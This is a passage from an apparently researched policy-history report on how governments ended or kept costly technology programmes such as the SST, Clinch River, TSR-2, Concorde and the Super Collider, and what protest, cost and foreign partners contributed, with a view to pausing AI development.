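In December 1970 the Senate voted against the SST by 52 to 41. The programme lost the final votes in March 1971, by 215 to 204 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Nixon had telephoned one wavering Republican senator and written to another, but both voted against him, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. In May the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving the programme, then 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it, according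 to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

### What the campaign added to the SST's own problems

The timing is the strongest evidence that the campaign mattered. Officials had known about the poor economics since 1963, and the damning reviews of 1969 changed neither Nixon's mind nor the vote in Congress. Yet the number of senators against the SST rose from about 19 in 1967 to 52 in 1970. By then, environmental groups had made the SST an issue in the 1970 elections. One of Magnuson's aides later said that Magnuson and Jackson had called in every favour they could, but that trading votes stops working once an issue has the whole country's attention. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits the opposition movement with the victory and considers the sonic boom the key to it.

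In 1970 the economy was also weak, the budget was tight, and the Vietnam War had made people more sceptical of the government's judgement. *The Supersonic Transport* praises Shurcliff and the other scientists, but it concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more urgent uses for the money. Expert testimony that the aircraft was premature and barely economic then settled the matter.

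The campaign was also partly responsible for weak demand, one of the programme's economic problems, so the two were not entirely separate causes. The FAA had based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land. When Nixon went ahead with the programme in 1969, his one concession to critics was a statement that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States, and in 1972 the FAA banned commercial aircraft from making sonic booms over land. Losing those routes made the aircraft harder to sell. Some demand remained, as HistoryNet reports that 26 airlines still had orders for 122 aircraft in 1971.

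The SST lost the final Senate vote by 51 to 46, so it would have won if three opponents had switched sides. The campaign quite likely moved three senators, directly or through their voters. But the vote was on money for two prototypes, and production would have cost much more, so Congress would soon have faced the same doubts about a larger sum. The campaign probably hastened the end of a programme that was already in trouble. Any estimate of how long the SST would otherwise have lasted is a guess, because its defenders had kept it going through eight years of bad news.

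### The Clinch River breeder reactor

A breeder reactor makes more plutonium fuel than it uses. Nixon approved the Clinch River demonstration plant in Tennessee in 1971, when officials expected nuclear power to grow so fast that uranium would run short. An account from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center suggests that Nixon cared less about the plant's commercial prospects than about jobs, votes and a show of faith in progress.

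President Jimmy Carter made the first serious attempt to end the Clinch River reactor project, because it was expensive and out of date and because plutonium can also fuel nuclear weapons. Congress kept funding it, and GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) described a stalemate that had lasted since 1977. Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981, backed the reactor, as did Senate majority leader Howard Baker of Tennessee.

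By then its costs had climbed steeply. The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* gives estimates of $699 million in 1971 and $2.2 billion in 1978, before construction began. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River*, whose full title calls the reactor "The SST of the Eighties", puts the cost at $8.8 billion. According to that paper, industry's contribution had been fixed at $257 million in 1972, so taxpayers had to cover every overrun.

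Part of the increase came from a different way of counting. Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) reported that the government had spent over $1 billion and that the Energy Department expected to need another $2.6 billion. GAO thought it might take $7.5 billion more, but $3.9 billion of that was interest on money the government would have to borrow.

The reason for building the reactor was disappearing too. Studies suggested that breeders would pay only if uranium cost at least $120 to $280 a pound in 1980 dollars, while the Energy Department expected a price of $48 in 1995. According to a review for Congress, breeders were unlikely to be economic before 2020.

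Environmental groups had fought the Clinch River breeder reactor for years, mainly over plutonium. In the spring of 1982, fifteen organisations formed the Taxpayers Coalition Against Clinch River, which concentrated on the reactor's cost. Southern Exposure's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Bagged* (1984) describes an alliance that included the Sierra Club, the Machinists Union, the Heritage Foundation and the National Taxpayers Union. Jill Lancelot of the taxpayers' group said that economic arguments brought liberals and conservatives together. The coalition organised in 30 communities and told people what the reactor's money could buy locally. Steelworkers in Pittsburgh sent their senator twelve frozen turkeys with the message "Freeze this Turkey".

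Some conservatives may also have wanted to punish Baker for pushing a tax increase through Congress, according to a story repeated in Science. Henry Sokolski, a Senate aide who helped plan the campaign, played this down but did not deny it. He thought clever anti-nuclear activists would have kept the reactor going for a few more years, because it had become such an embarrassment to the industry.

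### Would rising costs have ended Clinch River anyway?

The Clinch River breeder reactor was close to defeat before the Taxpayers Coalition existed. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* reports that the House science committee voted against it by 22 to 18 in May 1981. Later that year, 46 senators supported halving its funding and 48 opposed the cut, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981). In December 1982, after months of campaigning, the Senate still voted 49 to 48 to restore funding that the House had removed.

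The larger shift came in 1983, after a plan to share the cost had failed. The Senate had told the Energy Department to find more private money. The department's proposal in August left taxpayers with the burden, and the Congressional Budget Office found it would cost more than having the government pay for the reactor itself. The House voted against further funding in September. Coalition volunteers then spent six weeks telephoning people in important states. On 26 October the Senate refused the money by 56 votes to 40.

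Southern Exposure, whose author was an energy activist, reports that eight senators who had supported the reactor in 1982 changed sides. If all eight had kept supporting it, the vote would have been 48 to 48 and the project might have survived. If just one had still switched because of the cost, the project would have lost by 49 to 47. The lobbying in those last months was therefore decisive only if none of the eight would have switched without it, which is hard to believe after the cost-sharing plan failed.

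This calculation leaves out the campaign's earlier work. Three new senators who opposed the reactor had won their seats in 1982, and local groups had made the reactor an issue in several races. Years of opposition had also helped build the bloc of nearly fifty senators that the reactor's supporters had to beat each time. Still, economics explains more of the outcome at Clinch River than it does for the SST. The project needed a large sum to finish, and private investors would not provide it. Uranium was cheap, and the fuel shortage that would have justified the reactor was decades away.

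The decision held, and Congress did not rebuild the project under another name, as it did with much of Constellation. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Scotched breeder reactor is costly project to close* that the government had spent $1.6 billion and would pay at least another $175 million to settle its obligations. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel write in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (2009) that American development of this kind of reactor essentially ended with the project.

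### Harrison's estimates of what protest achieves

In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison tried to quantify the effect of protest and asked whether people calling for a pause in AI development had any successful predecessors. He looked for technologies that resembled AI in the forces behind them, such as large profits or strategic rivalry, and in the reasons for restraint, such as fear of catastrophe. His six cases were geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer) and genetically modified crops.

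Harrison spent two to four hours reading about each case and then judged how far protest had raised the probability of the outcome. He counted public advocacy, such as open letters, as protest. The third column below shows how closely each case resembles a government ending its own programme.

| Outcome | Effect of protest (percentage points) | What stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's SCoPEx geoengineering test cancelled | 30–60 | A university experiment |
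| Britain's SPICE geoengineering test cancelled | 10–30 | A university experiment |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 | An arsenal inherited from the Soviet Union |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons plans | 1–15 | A government programme |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 | A president's policy |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 | International agreements |
| Britain's stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 | Government targets |
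| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 | Commercial power stations |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 | A commercial product |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs | 1–10 | A commercial product |
| Europe stops approving new modified crops | 30–50 | A commercial product |

Sweden is the only case where one government stopped developing a strategic technology of its own, and it has one of the lowest estimates. Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and they wanted the money for the welfare state. Protest groups mattered mainly because they strengthened opposition within the governing party, which might have split if the government had gone ahead with the programme. The highest estimates are for climate targets and a university experiment, which are much easier to change than a weapons programme with factories and a military customer.

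The SPICE case shows how hard such judgements are. The organisers postponed the test on 26 September 2011, and the campaigners' open letter appeared later the same day, so the letter cannot have caused the delay. But the organisers delayed the test partly because they expected opposition. The project's lead scientist blamed the eventual cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent.

Harrison acknowledged these limits and disclosed that he had joined AI protests. Like Maas, he chose cases in which restraint had succeeded, so his list cannot show how often protest fails. One reader suggested a possible bias in the other direction, because successful protests tend to be short and people may forget them, as they forget technologies that nobody built. Harrison mentioned the SST only in a note, where he wrote that technical difficulties and rising costs may have mattered more than protest.

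### Correcting the measure

Harrison at first defined the effect of protest as 100 per cent minus the probability that the outcome would have happened without it. Jobst Heitzig objected in a comment on the essay that this treats the outcome as certain once a protest has taken place. A programme that ended after a protest might still have survived, so the right comparison is between its chance of ending with protest and its chance of ending without it.

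Let *x* be the probability that a programme ends without protest and *y* the probability that it ends with protest. The original measure was

1 − *x*

and the corrected one is

*y* − *x*

Suppose a troubled reactor project has a 60 per cent chance of ending without protest and a 70 per cent chance with it. The original measure puts the effect of protest at 40 percentage points, but the true effect is 10. The measure would still be 40 if protest made no difference, or if it annoyed legislators and cut the chance of ending to 50 per cent, an effect of minus 10. The measure always overstates the effect by 1 − *y*, the chance that the programme would have survived the protest.

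The corrected measure still does not give the chance that protest caused a past ending. Of 100 projects like this reactor, all facing protest, 70 would end. Assuming that protest never saves a project, 60 of those 70 would have ended anyway. Protest would therefore have caused 10 of the 70 endings, or about 14 per cent.

Harrison accepted the objection the next day and changed his definition, but he did not say in his reply whether he had re-estimated the ranges. If he had not, they are upper limits. For example, his range of 10 to 30 points for Germany would then mean that the phase-out was 70 to 90 per cent likely without protest. The effect of protest would be smaller than 10 to 30 points unless protest had made the phase-out certain.

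### Sixty-one cancelled computer systems

A broader set of cases comes from public services. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) at the Data Justice Lab found 61 cases in which governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled automated decision systems. These systems make decisions or help officials make them, for example about who may be cheating on benefits or where to send police. The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each pause or cancellation.

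| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
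| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

There were 147 recorded factors, an average of 2.4 for each system, so most cancellations had more than one recorded cause. Civil society (campaign groups, unions and other organisations outside government) had a recorded role in fewer than half of them. Officials in the German state of Baden-Württemberg dropped a system for predicting burglaries after commissioning an independent evaluation. In Los Angeles, by contrast, a local coalition called for an official review of two police systems. The inspector general found many problems, and the police stopped using one system in 2019 and the other in 2020.

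The 61 cases include 18 bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that came before any confirmed use and so were not terminations. Nine of the 61 were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing that campaigners had worked for years to win. If the researchers counted civil society as a factor in all nine, they counted it in 17 of the other 52 cases, or about a third.

Even that share may be too high, because Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking researchers and campaign groups and by searching the media and public documents. These methods would seldom find a system that an agency switched off without telling anyone. They also did not count systems that survived a campaign, so the study cannot show whether campaigning makes cancellation more likely.

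The list also leaves out the systems that governments have bought and dropped since chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular, because the researchers finished gathering cases in September 2020, two years before they published it. Most of the systems it does include were much smaller than a reactor or an airliner, and fewer jobs depended on them.

### One contributor among several

A government can end a programme without a campaign against it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before its public knew they existed, and 35 of the 61 automated systems ended without any recorded criticism from civil society. A campaign also does not guarantee that a programme will end. The Citizens League had been campaigning for two years when Congress comfortably approved funding for the SST in 1969. Australia's "robodebt" system, which sent out thousands of false demands for benefit repayments, ran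 for nearly four years despite protests, press reports and official reviews.

A campaign can overcome the imbalance Olson described, in which a programme's beneficiaries organise and taxpayers do not. Shurcliff's members cared far more about noise than about their few dollars of tax. The groups that opposed Clinch River already had members, staff and local branches, so they did not have to organise taxpayers from nothing. They gave legislators reason to fear voting for the programme as well as reason to think it wasteful.

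Campaigners also needed somebody with a veto. Congress had to approve money for the SST and Clinch River every year, so campaigners could lose several votes and still win a later one. They would not have had these repeated chances in a closed state or against a British cabinet with a secure majority.

Both American campaigns were strongest when they could offer fiscal conservatives a saving. A similar alliance formed in 1995, when environmentalists and fiscal conservatives joined to oppose federal nuclear research. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Congress cut its support for that research by more than a third that year.

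It is much less clear whether a campaign can end a government programme that works and stays within budget, because the SST and Clinch River were neither cheap nor successful. Harrison's best examples of campaigners beating a profitable technology are genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in Germany. In both cases, governments restricted what private companies could sell or operate and had no programme of their own to give up.

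## Are programmes harder to end when more than one government pays?

A government finds a joint programme harder to end if it cannot leave without its partner's consent. Britain faced this with Concorde, which it kept in 1965 while cancelling TSR-2, a bomber it was paying for alone. But most joint projects let partners leave, and one that needs every partner's money can be easier to end than a national one. When governments run separate programmes on the same technology, each can stop its own without the others' consent, but the others may continue.

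### Why the exit rule matters

Suppose each government funding a programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of deciding to stop, and governments decide independently. A programme with one sponsor then has a 10 per cent annual chance of ending. With two sponsors, the chance falls to 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) if both must agree to end it, but rises to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if either may leave and neither can afford to continue alone. Over ten years, the programme would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving with one sponsor, 90 per cent with two that must agree to stop, and 12 per cent with two that can each leave.

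In Tsebelis's terms, each rule adds a veto player, who can block the ending under the first rule and the continuation under the second. Real partners seldom decide independently, because they get the same bad news about costs. The more their doubts coincide, the closer both figures come to the 10 per cent for a single sponsor.

### How TSR-2 lost its supporters

TSR-2 was a supersonic aircraft that the Royal Air Force planned in the late 1950s for low-level bombing and reconnaissance. The sociologists John Law and Michel Callon used it to study how a large project gathers support and loses it. In their account, a project's "global" network consists of the outside bodies that give it money and permission, or at least agree not to interfere. Its "local" network consists of the designers, contractors and machinery that this support pays for. Outside support gives the managers some time to make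 mistakes in private, but they eventually have to deliver what they promised.

In 1957 the RAF wanted a new combat aircraft, but the Ministry of Defence planned to rely on missiles and would not accept another strategic bomber. The Treasury would pay for one new type at most and wanted it to be cheap. The Ministry of Supply, which bought the aircraft, wanted a contract big enough to make rival manufacturers merge. The Navy was buying a small bomber called the Buccaneer and wanted the RAF to buy it too, which would have lowered the unit price. So the RAF asked for a large, long-range, supersonic aircraft that the Buccaneer could not replace. This satisfied most of the others, and the Navy was still hostile but had been outmanoeuvred.

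Law and Callon argued that a project's managers need to be the only channel between the two networks, which the managers of TSR-2 never were. The British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), formed by the merger the ministry wanted, controlled only about 30 per cent of the spending. The ministry chose the engine supplier against the unanimous advice of the designers. RAF officers kept discussing improvements directly with suppliers, and suppliers bypassed BAC to deal with officials. In December 1962 an engine blew up during a ground test, and engineers did not find the cause until the summer of 1964. The estimated cost of the whole programme rose from at most £250 million in January 1959 to about £604 million in January 1965, although the two figures were calculated slightly differently.

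The dispute became public in 1963. Australia chose a similar American aircraft, the F-111, and Britain's opposition Labour Party attacked the cost of TSR-2. The aircraft made a successful first flight 18 days before the election of October 1964, which Labour narrowly won. By then even the RAF was wavering. Its senior officers doubted they would get all 150 aircraft, and a smaller number would be too valuable to risk in an ordinary war. The F-111 was already in production and did much the same job.

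When the cabinet met in April 1965, it had no majority for keeping TSR-2, for cancelling it outright or for replacing it with the F-111. Ministers agreed to cancel it and take an option on the F-111 with no commitment to buy, which suited both groups who wanted to cancel. James Callaghan, the chancellor, announced the decision on 6 April. A week later the government defeated a censure motion by 26 votes. It eventually dropped the F-111 as well, and the RAF ended up with Buccaneers.

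The network theory describes this well but would have been less useful for predicting it, since anyone can say that a cancelled project lost its supporters. The important point for sponsorship is that TSR-2's supporters, the government departments and the air force, were all parts of one state, and no foreign government had a right to object when they changed their minds.

### Why the same government kept Concorde

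Labour wanted to drop Concorde too. Within two weeks of the 1964 election it announced an urgent review of the airliner, which Britain was building with France under a treaty of 29 November 1962. The treaty had no exit clause. British ministers had reportedly preferred this because they feared France would pull out. France now refused to end the project. Harold Wilson, the prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that if Britain had broken the treaty, France could have taken it to the International Court of Justice and would probably have won. In January 1965 the government said it would carry on.

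The treaty is a good explanation for that decision, because several other considerations favoured keeping TSR-2 and cancelling Concorde. TSR-2 was already flying, whereas nobody had yet built a Concorde, so cancelling Concorde would have wasted less work. TSR-2 also had a military purpose and, until late in its life, the backing of a powerful service. However, the RAF could buy an American aircraft instead, while a supersonic airliner had no comparable substitute.

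The two decisions also affected each other. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) reports from the cabinet's papers that Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, warned colleagues in January 1965 that BAC could not survive the "dual blow" of losing both aircraft. If he was right, the government could have cancelled only one without BAC collapsing, even if it had been the sole sponsor of each. The treaty may then have determined which aircraft survived, but not whether one did.

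France also had influence over Britain outside the treaty. In March 1969 British ministers wanted to leave the European Airbus project, and they kept Concorde partly because abandoning both would have cast doubt on their commitment to building aircraft with other Europeans. Britain was also trying to join the European Economic Community and did not want to annoy France, which had already blocked it twice and could have done so again. Membership mattered more to Britain than the money a court could have made it pay for leaving Concorde.

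By 1970 the diplomatic case for keeping Concorde was weaker than ministers made it sound. Officials advised that cancelling the aircraft would save about £150 million, and the Foreign Office thought it would do little harm to the negotiations with Europe. Geoffrey Rippon, the Conservative technology minister, who supported Concorde, nevertheless told the cabinet that Britain had to keep the French on its side. Kelsey concludes that ministers hoodwinked the cabinet. A programme's defenders can therefore use a foreign partner to argue for it at home even when the partner has made no threat.

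Labour ministers had meanwhile come to think that they could withdraw from Concorde. Barbara Castle, a member of the cabinet, wrote in her diary that most of them thought it politically impossible to cancel the project before the next election but aimed to do so immediately afterwards. If she was right, they were by then more worried about voters than about the treaty. Labour lost the election in June 1970.

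Having a partner also protected the programme's existence much more than its size. In the mid-1960s officials expected factories to build 150 Concordes. By the end of 1973 the manufacturers themselves thought the existing design would attract only about forty orders, and British departments recommended limiting production to fourteen for commercial use. Only the two countries' state-owned airlines bought any. Kelsey calls this a masked cancellation. Most of the planned production never happened, but the programme was not terminated, because Concorde went into service and flew until 2003.

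### The space station and the Super Collider

On 23 June 1993, the US House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep building a space station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The American Institute of Physics' *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) lists those who tried to save it.

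| | Space station | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| First cost estimate | $8 billion (1984) | $4 billion (mid-1980s) |
| Estimate by 1993 | $25 billion, after cutbacks | Up to $11 billion |
| Foreign partners | Canada, Japan and European states | None with a large share |
| Main places that gained | Alabama, California, Florida, Texas | Texas |
| House votes, June 1993 | Kept, 216–215 and 220–196 | Ended, 280–150 |

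The comparison is useful because the same members voted on both projects within about a day. At least 66 of the 216 members who voted to keep the station did not vote to keep the collider. The presence of 114 new members, many of them elected on promises to cut spending, cannot alone explain why the House treated the two projects differently. Both projects also cost roughly three times their first estimates.

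The June vote did not end the collider. The House had also voted to end it in 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate had saved it, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). The Senate supported it again in 1993, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a bill that gave it $640 million. Supporters in the House then tried to avoid a direct vote on the collider, but their motion lost by 264 to 159, according to AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993). On 19 October the House voted by 282 to 143 to send the bill back with an instruction to end the project. J. Bennett Johnston, the collider's main defender in the Senate, thought the House was wrong but said the negotiators had to accommodate it.

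The Senate gave way, and the $640 million went towards closing down the project. The government had already spent about $2 billion, and workers had dug 11 miles of a planned 54-mile circular tunnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*.

### Did foreign partners save the station?

Canada, Japan and several European countries had signed an agreement in 1988 to build parts of the station. Unlike the Concorde treaty, it let a partner withdraw on a year's notice and made each country's contribution depend on its own budget process. Congress could therefore have legally ended American participation. The partners could not have vetoed that decision, although it would have angered them and left their laboratories with nothing to attach to.

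It is hard to say what difference they made on 23 June, because the vote was so close that anything that swayed a single member decided it. NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, had made more than 100 telephone calls to undecided members in 36 hours, and Vice President Al Gore spoke to about two dozen representatives. The Los Angeles Times reported that supporters in the debate talked about explorers, the American frontier and the future of the aerospace industry rather than promises to allies. A second vote on 28 June was more comfortable, at 220 to 196, but AIP noted that some members were absent and that Goldin had spent another eight hours on the telephone.

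The next year's vote is better evidence. Late in 1993 the Clinton administration brought Russia into the project, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. In June 1994 the House rejected another attempt to end the station, by 278 to 155. Almost all the members were the same as the year before, but 62 more voted to keep the station. NASA had also had a year to improve the design and lobby for it, but Russia's involvement gave members a foreign-policy reason to support a project whose scientific value many of them doubted.

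### What the collider lacked

Particle physicists had spent several years discussing a giant accelerator that many countries would build together. The American proposal of 1983 was for a machine of similar size, but its purpose was to put the United States back in the lead. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, argues that this made it hard to ask other countries for money later, since they could join only as junior partners. In The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, a Harvard physicist complained that the government asked Japan to pay for the project but never to help manage it. Another said officials had rejected a possible site on the Canadian border because part of it was outside the United States.

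George H. W. Bush's administration hoped for up to $1.7 billion from abroad for the collider. By June 1992 only India had made a firm promise, of $50 million (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Early in 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, drafted a letter for Clinton to send to Japan's prime minister, asking for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected strongly because it thought Japan would conclude that Clinton cared more about the collider than about aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter. Riordan found the memos about the letter when the Clinton library released them in 2014, and they helped convince him that the collider was too big for any one country.

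He thinks a Japanese contribution might have kept the project alive. A billion dollars would have covered only about 9 per cent of an $11 billion cost, and 70 members would have had to change their votes to reverse the House result in October 1993. But the collider could survive a defeat in the House, as it had in 1992, when it lost there by 51 votes and the Senate rescued it. The margin in 1993 was 139, so 44 members would have had to change sides to bring it back to 51. That is still a lot to expect from one contribution, but not an absurd number.

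The collider also had weaknesses that had nothing to do with foreign money.

- **Where the work was.** Basuchoudhary, Pecorino and Shughart (1999), in *Reversal of Fortune*, argue that members from many states supported the collider while their own state might win it, and had much less reason to once Texas had been chosen. This cannot be the whole story, because in 1989, after Texas had won, the House still voted by 331 to 92 to start construction. Losing the contest may have left members indifferent until the costs rose. Riordan (2017), in *Issues that pushed the SSC’s demise*, describes the later vote as one of northern industrial states against the South. The station's work was more widely spread, but 18 of California's 52 members voted to end it although companies there had contracts worth more than $6 billion.
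- **The White House.** Clinton's officials lobbied hard for the station, whereas Riordan calls his support for the collider lukewarm. Both senators from Texas were prominent critics of his economic plan, which can't have helped.
- **Purpose.** Physicists had gained their influence in Washington after 1945 because politicians connected physics with national security, as Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, explains. The Soviet Union no longer existed by 1993, and the collider had no military use. The station had begun as a Cold War project too, but it could offer the public astronauts.
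- **Management.** Physicists and engineers from the defence industry clashed over how to run the collider, and it gained a reputation for being out of control. Several well-known physicists in other fields opposed it in public because they feared for their own funding.

As in Britain, the two outcomes were linked. Congressional aides told the Los Angeles Times that the station's narrow survival made the House much more likely to end the collider the next day. The close vote had shown how strong the budget-cutters were. Some members who had just spared a $25 billion project may also have wanted to show that they could cut something.

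The American pair is weaker evidence for the value of partners than it first appears, because the collider lacked more than foreign money. It also had no president who would fight for it, and it was concentrated in one state. The change in the station vote between 1993 and 1994 is more persuasive because far fewer other things had changed.

### How CERN's collider survived

The Large Hadron Collider, a similar but smaller machine near Geneva, had comparable difficulties, and its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. It belongs to CERN, a laboratory that many European countries own jointly. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb explain in their history *Tunnel Visions* that CERN answers to a council of its member states, which generally works by consensus. No parliament held an annual vote on whether to continue the collider, and no parliamentary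 committee could make its managers testify under oath about overruns.

A member state can leave CERN, as Spain did from 1969 to 1983, but it cannot cancel a single expensive machine as Congress did. The council also held off approving the collider until countries outside CERN, including the United States and Japan, had promised to contribute. The collider may therefore have survived partly because its sponsors rejected riskier and more expensive plans before they began. Riordan thinks a smaller American machine at an existing laboratory would probably have survived too, even with a single sponsor.

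### When a partner leaves

In May 1965, a month after cancelling TSR-2, Britain agreed with France to develop another military aircraft. The Anglo-French Variable Geometry aircraft (AFVG) would have had wings that swung back in flight. France withdrew in June 1967, citing the cost. France's leading military aircraft company, Dassault, had never liked the project and was working on a swing-wing fighter of its own.

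In some ways the AFVG is a better comparison for Concorde than TSR-2 is, because the same two governments paid for both in the same years. They had agreed on the AFVG in a memorandum, which was much easier to abandon than a treaty like Concorde's. France also had an alternative at home and a company that would gain from French withdrawal. Either difference could explain why Concorde survived and the AFVG did not, but having two sponsors was not enough to protect the AFVG.

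Britain still wanted a swing-wing aircraft, so it joined new partners, West Germany and Italy, in a project that became the Tornado. Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands dropped out early, but the remaining three countries could afford to continue, and the Tornado entered service around 1980.

The United States also left a larger project, ITER, an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can produce more energy than it needs to keep going. The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Europe and Japan had been designing it together since the late 1980s. By 1998 the estimated cost of building it was around $10 billion. Many members of Congress thought this was too much, and some American physicists doubted the design would work. Congress told the Energy Department to stop taking part, and the United States had left by the end of 1999.

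When one partner leaves, the others have to pay more. If four partners share $10 billion equally, each pays $2.5 billion, and if one leaves, each of the other three has to pay another $833 million. Further departures would raise the shares again, and this can cause a project to collapse. After the United States left ITER, the remaining partners avoided this by choosing a smaller reactor at about half the cost. The United States rejoined in 2003.

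ITER's members made leaving harder when they signed a new agreement in 2006. No member could withdraw for the first ten years, the European host could not withdraw at all, and a member that left later would still owe its share of the construction costs. But an international agreement can make a government liable for a debt without making its legislature pay on time. In December 2007 Congress provided only about $11 million of the $160 million that the White House had requested for ITER that year. The United States remained a member, and Congress later resumed the payments.

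Joint projects are therefore most secure when partners cannot leave cheaply, when none has a good alternative at home, and when the rest could continue if any one of them left. The Concorde treaty met the first condition in 1965. Neither Britain nor France could easily have built the aircraft alone, so the project would have been fragile if the treaty had allowed either to withdraw.

### Separate programmes on the same technology

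When several governments or companies are separately developing the same technology, as AI companies are today, the others can continue if one stops. Congress ended the American supersonic airliner programme in 1971, but Concorde and a Soviet rival still went into service. Congress also cancelled the Super Collider in 1993, and in 2012 physicists using CERN's collider found the Higgs boson, which the American machine had been designed to look for.

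A government may be more willing to end a programme when an ally's programme can provide a substitute. The RAF could consider giving up TSR-2 because the Americans were selling the F-111, and opponents of the Super Collider asked why American physicists did not join the European project instead. A hostile country's programme is a reason to continue, and a friendly competitor's sometimes is too. In 1974 Tony Benn, the industry secretary, defended Concorde to the British cabinet as the one British product that was supremely better than anything else in the world.

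The best-known argument about parallel sponsors concerns fifteenth-century China. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming dynasty sent seven fleets, under the admiral Zheng He, to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 people. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), blamed the end of the voyages on a power struggle between two factions at court. He argued that because a single government ruled all of China, its decision could halt the fleets everywhere, and once the shipyards had gone, nobody was left to prove that the decision had been a mistake.

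Diamond contrasted this with Christopher Columbus, who wanted ships to reach Asia by sailing west. The king of Portugal and two Spanish nobles refused him. The king and queen of Spain also refused at first but later changed their minds. Europe had hundreds of rulers, so one ruler's refusal was not final.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each ruler has a probability *q* of refusing, and *n* rulers decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

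1 − *q*ⁿ

If each ruler is 80 per cent likely to refuse, an explorer who can ask only one has a 20 per cent chance of getting ships, while one who can ask five has a 67 per cent chance. By the same arithmetic, if five governments are each 80 per cent likely to give up a dangerous technology, the chance that all five will do so is only 33 per cent.

More sponsors also give bad ideas more chances of being funded. Columbus thought Asia was far closer than it is, and the experts who advised against his plan were right about the distance. He and his crew would probably have died at sea if the Americas had not lain between Europe and Asia.

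Historians have several objections to Diamond's account of the fleets. One is that the voyages ended in stages, not by a single decision. A new emperor halted them in 1424, his successor sent out a final fleet in the early 1430s, and the court never ordered another. According to a well-known but doubtful story, an official hid or destroyed Zheng He's records in the 1470s to prevent a revival, which would suggest that some people at court still thought one was possible.

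The court also had sensible reasons to stop. The fleets were expensive, and the main military threat came from the Mongols in the north. The rebuilt Grand Canal now carried grain to the capital, so the state had less need of seagoing ships. Edward Dreyer argued in *Zheng He* (2007) that the voyages were meant to display Ming power and persuade foreign rulers to pay tribute. On that view, ending them did not mean abandoning a project of exploration like Columbus's.

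Diamond also compares the end of a Chinese programme with the start of a European one. A united China could start programmes on a scale no European ruler could afford. Its fleets were far larger than that of Columbus, who crossed the Atlantic with three ships and about 90 men. The geographer James Blaut disputed Diamond's further claim that mountains and an indented coastline had kept Europe divided, but this matters less here because a divided continent offers more sponsors whatever the cause of the division.

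The most damaging objection is that ending the fleets did not end Chinese seafaring. The Ming court was the only sponsor of the great fleets, but it never controlled everyone who could build a ship. Merchants from the southern coast kept sailing to South-East Asia, often illegally, even though the government had restricted private overseas trade since the 1370s, before the fleets existed. In 1567 the court legalised much of their trade.

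## How did governments end their own artificial intelligence programmes?

Governments have cut back or ended artificial intelligence (AI) programmes several times since 1970, usually by moving the money to other research. Researchers often objected, but they rarely won support from anyone who controlled the money. The research shrank, for about a decade in Britain's case, and recovered when the same government funded it again or somebody else paid for it.

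Early AI research is a good test because it had few sponsors. The main one in Britain was the Science Research Council (SRC), which funded university science, and the main one in the United States was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Figures in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) show that DARPA still supplied nearly three-quarters of federal spending on AI in 1984.

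### Britain and the Lighthill report

Donald Michie built up AI research at Edinburgh University in the 1960s with a large grant from the Science Research Council. By the early 1970s Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, both wanted expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who had never worked on AI, for an outsider's view of the whole field.

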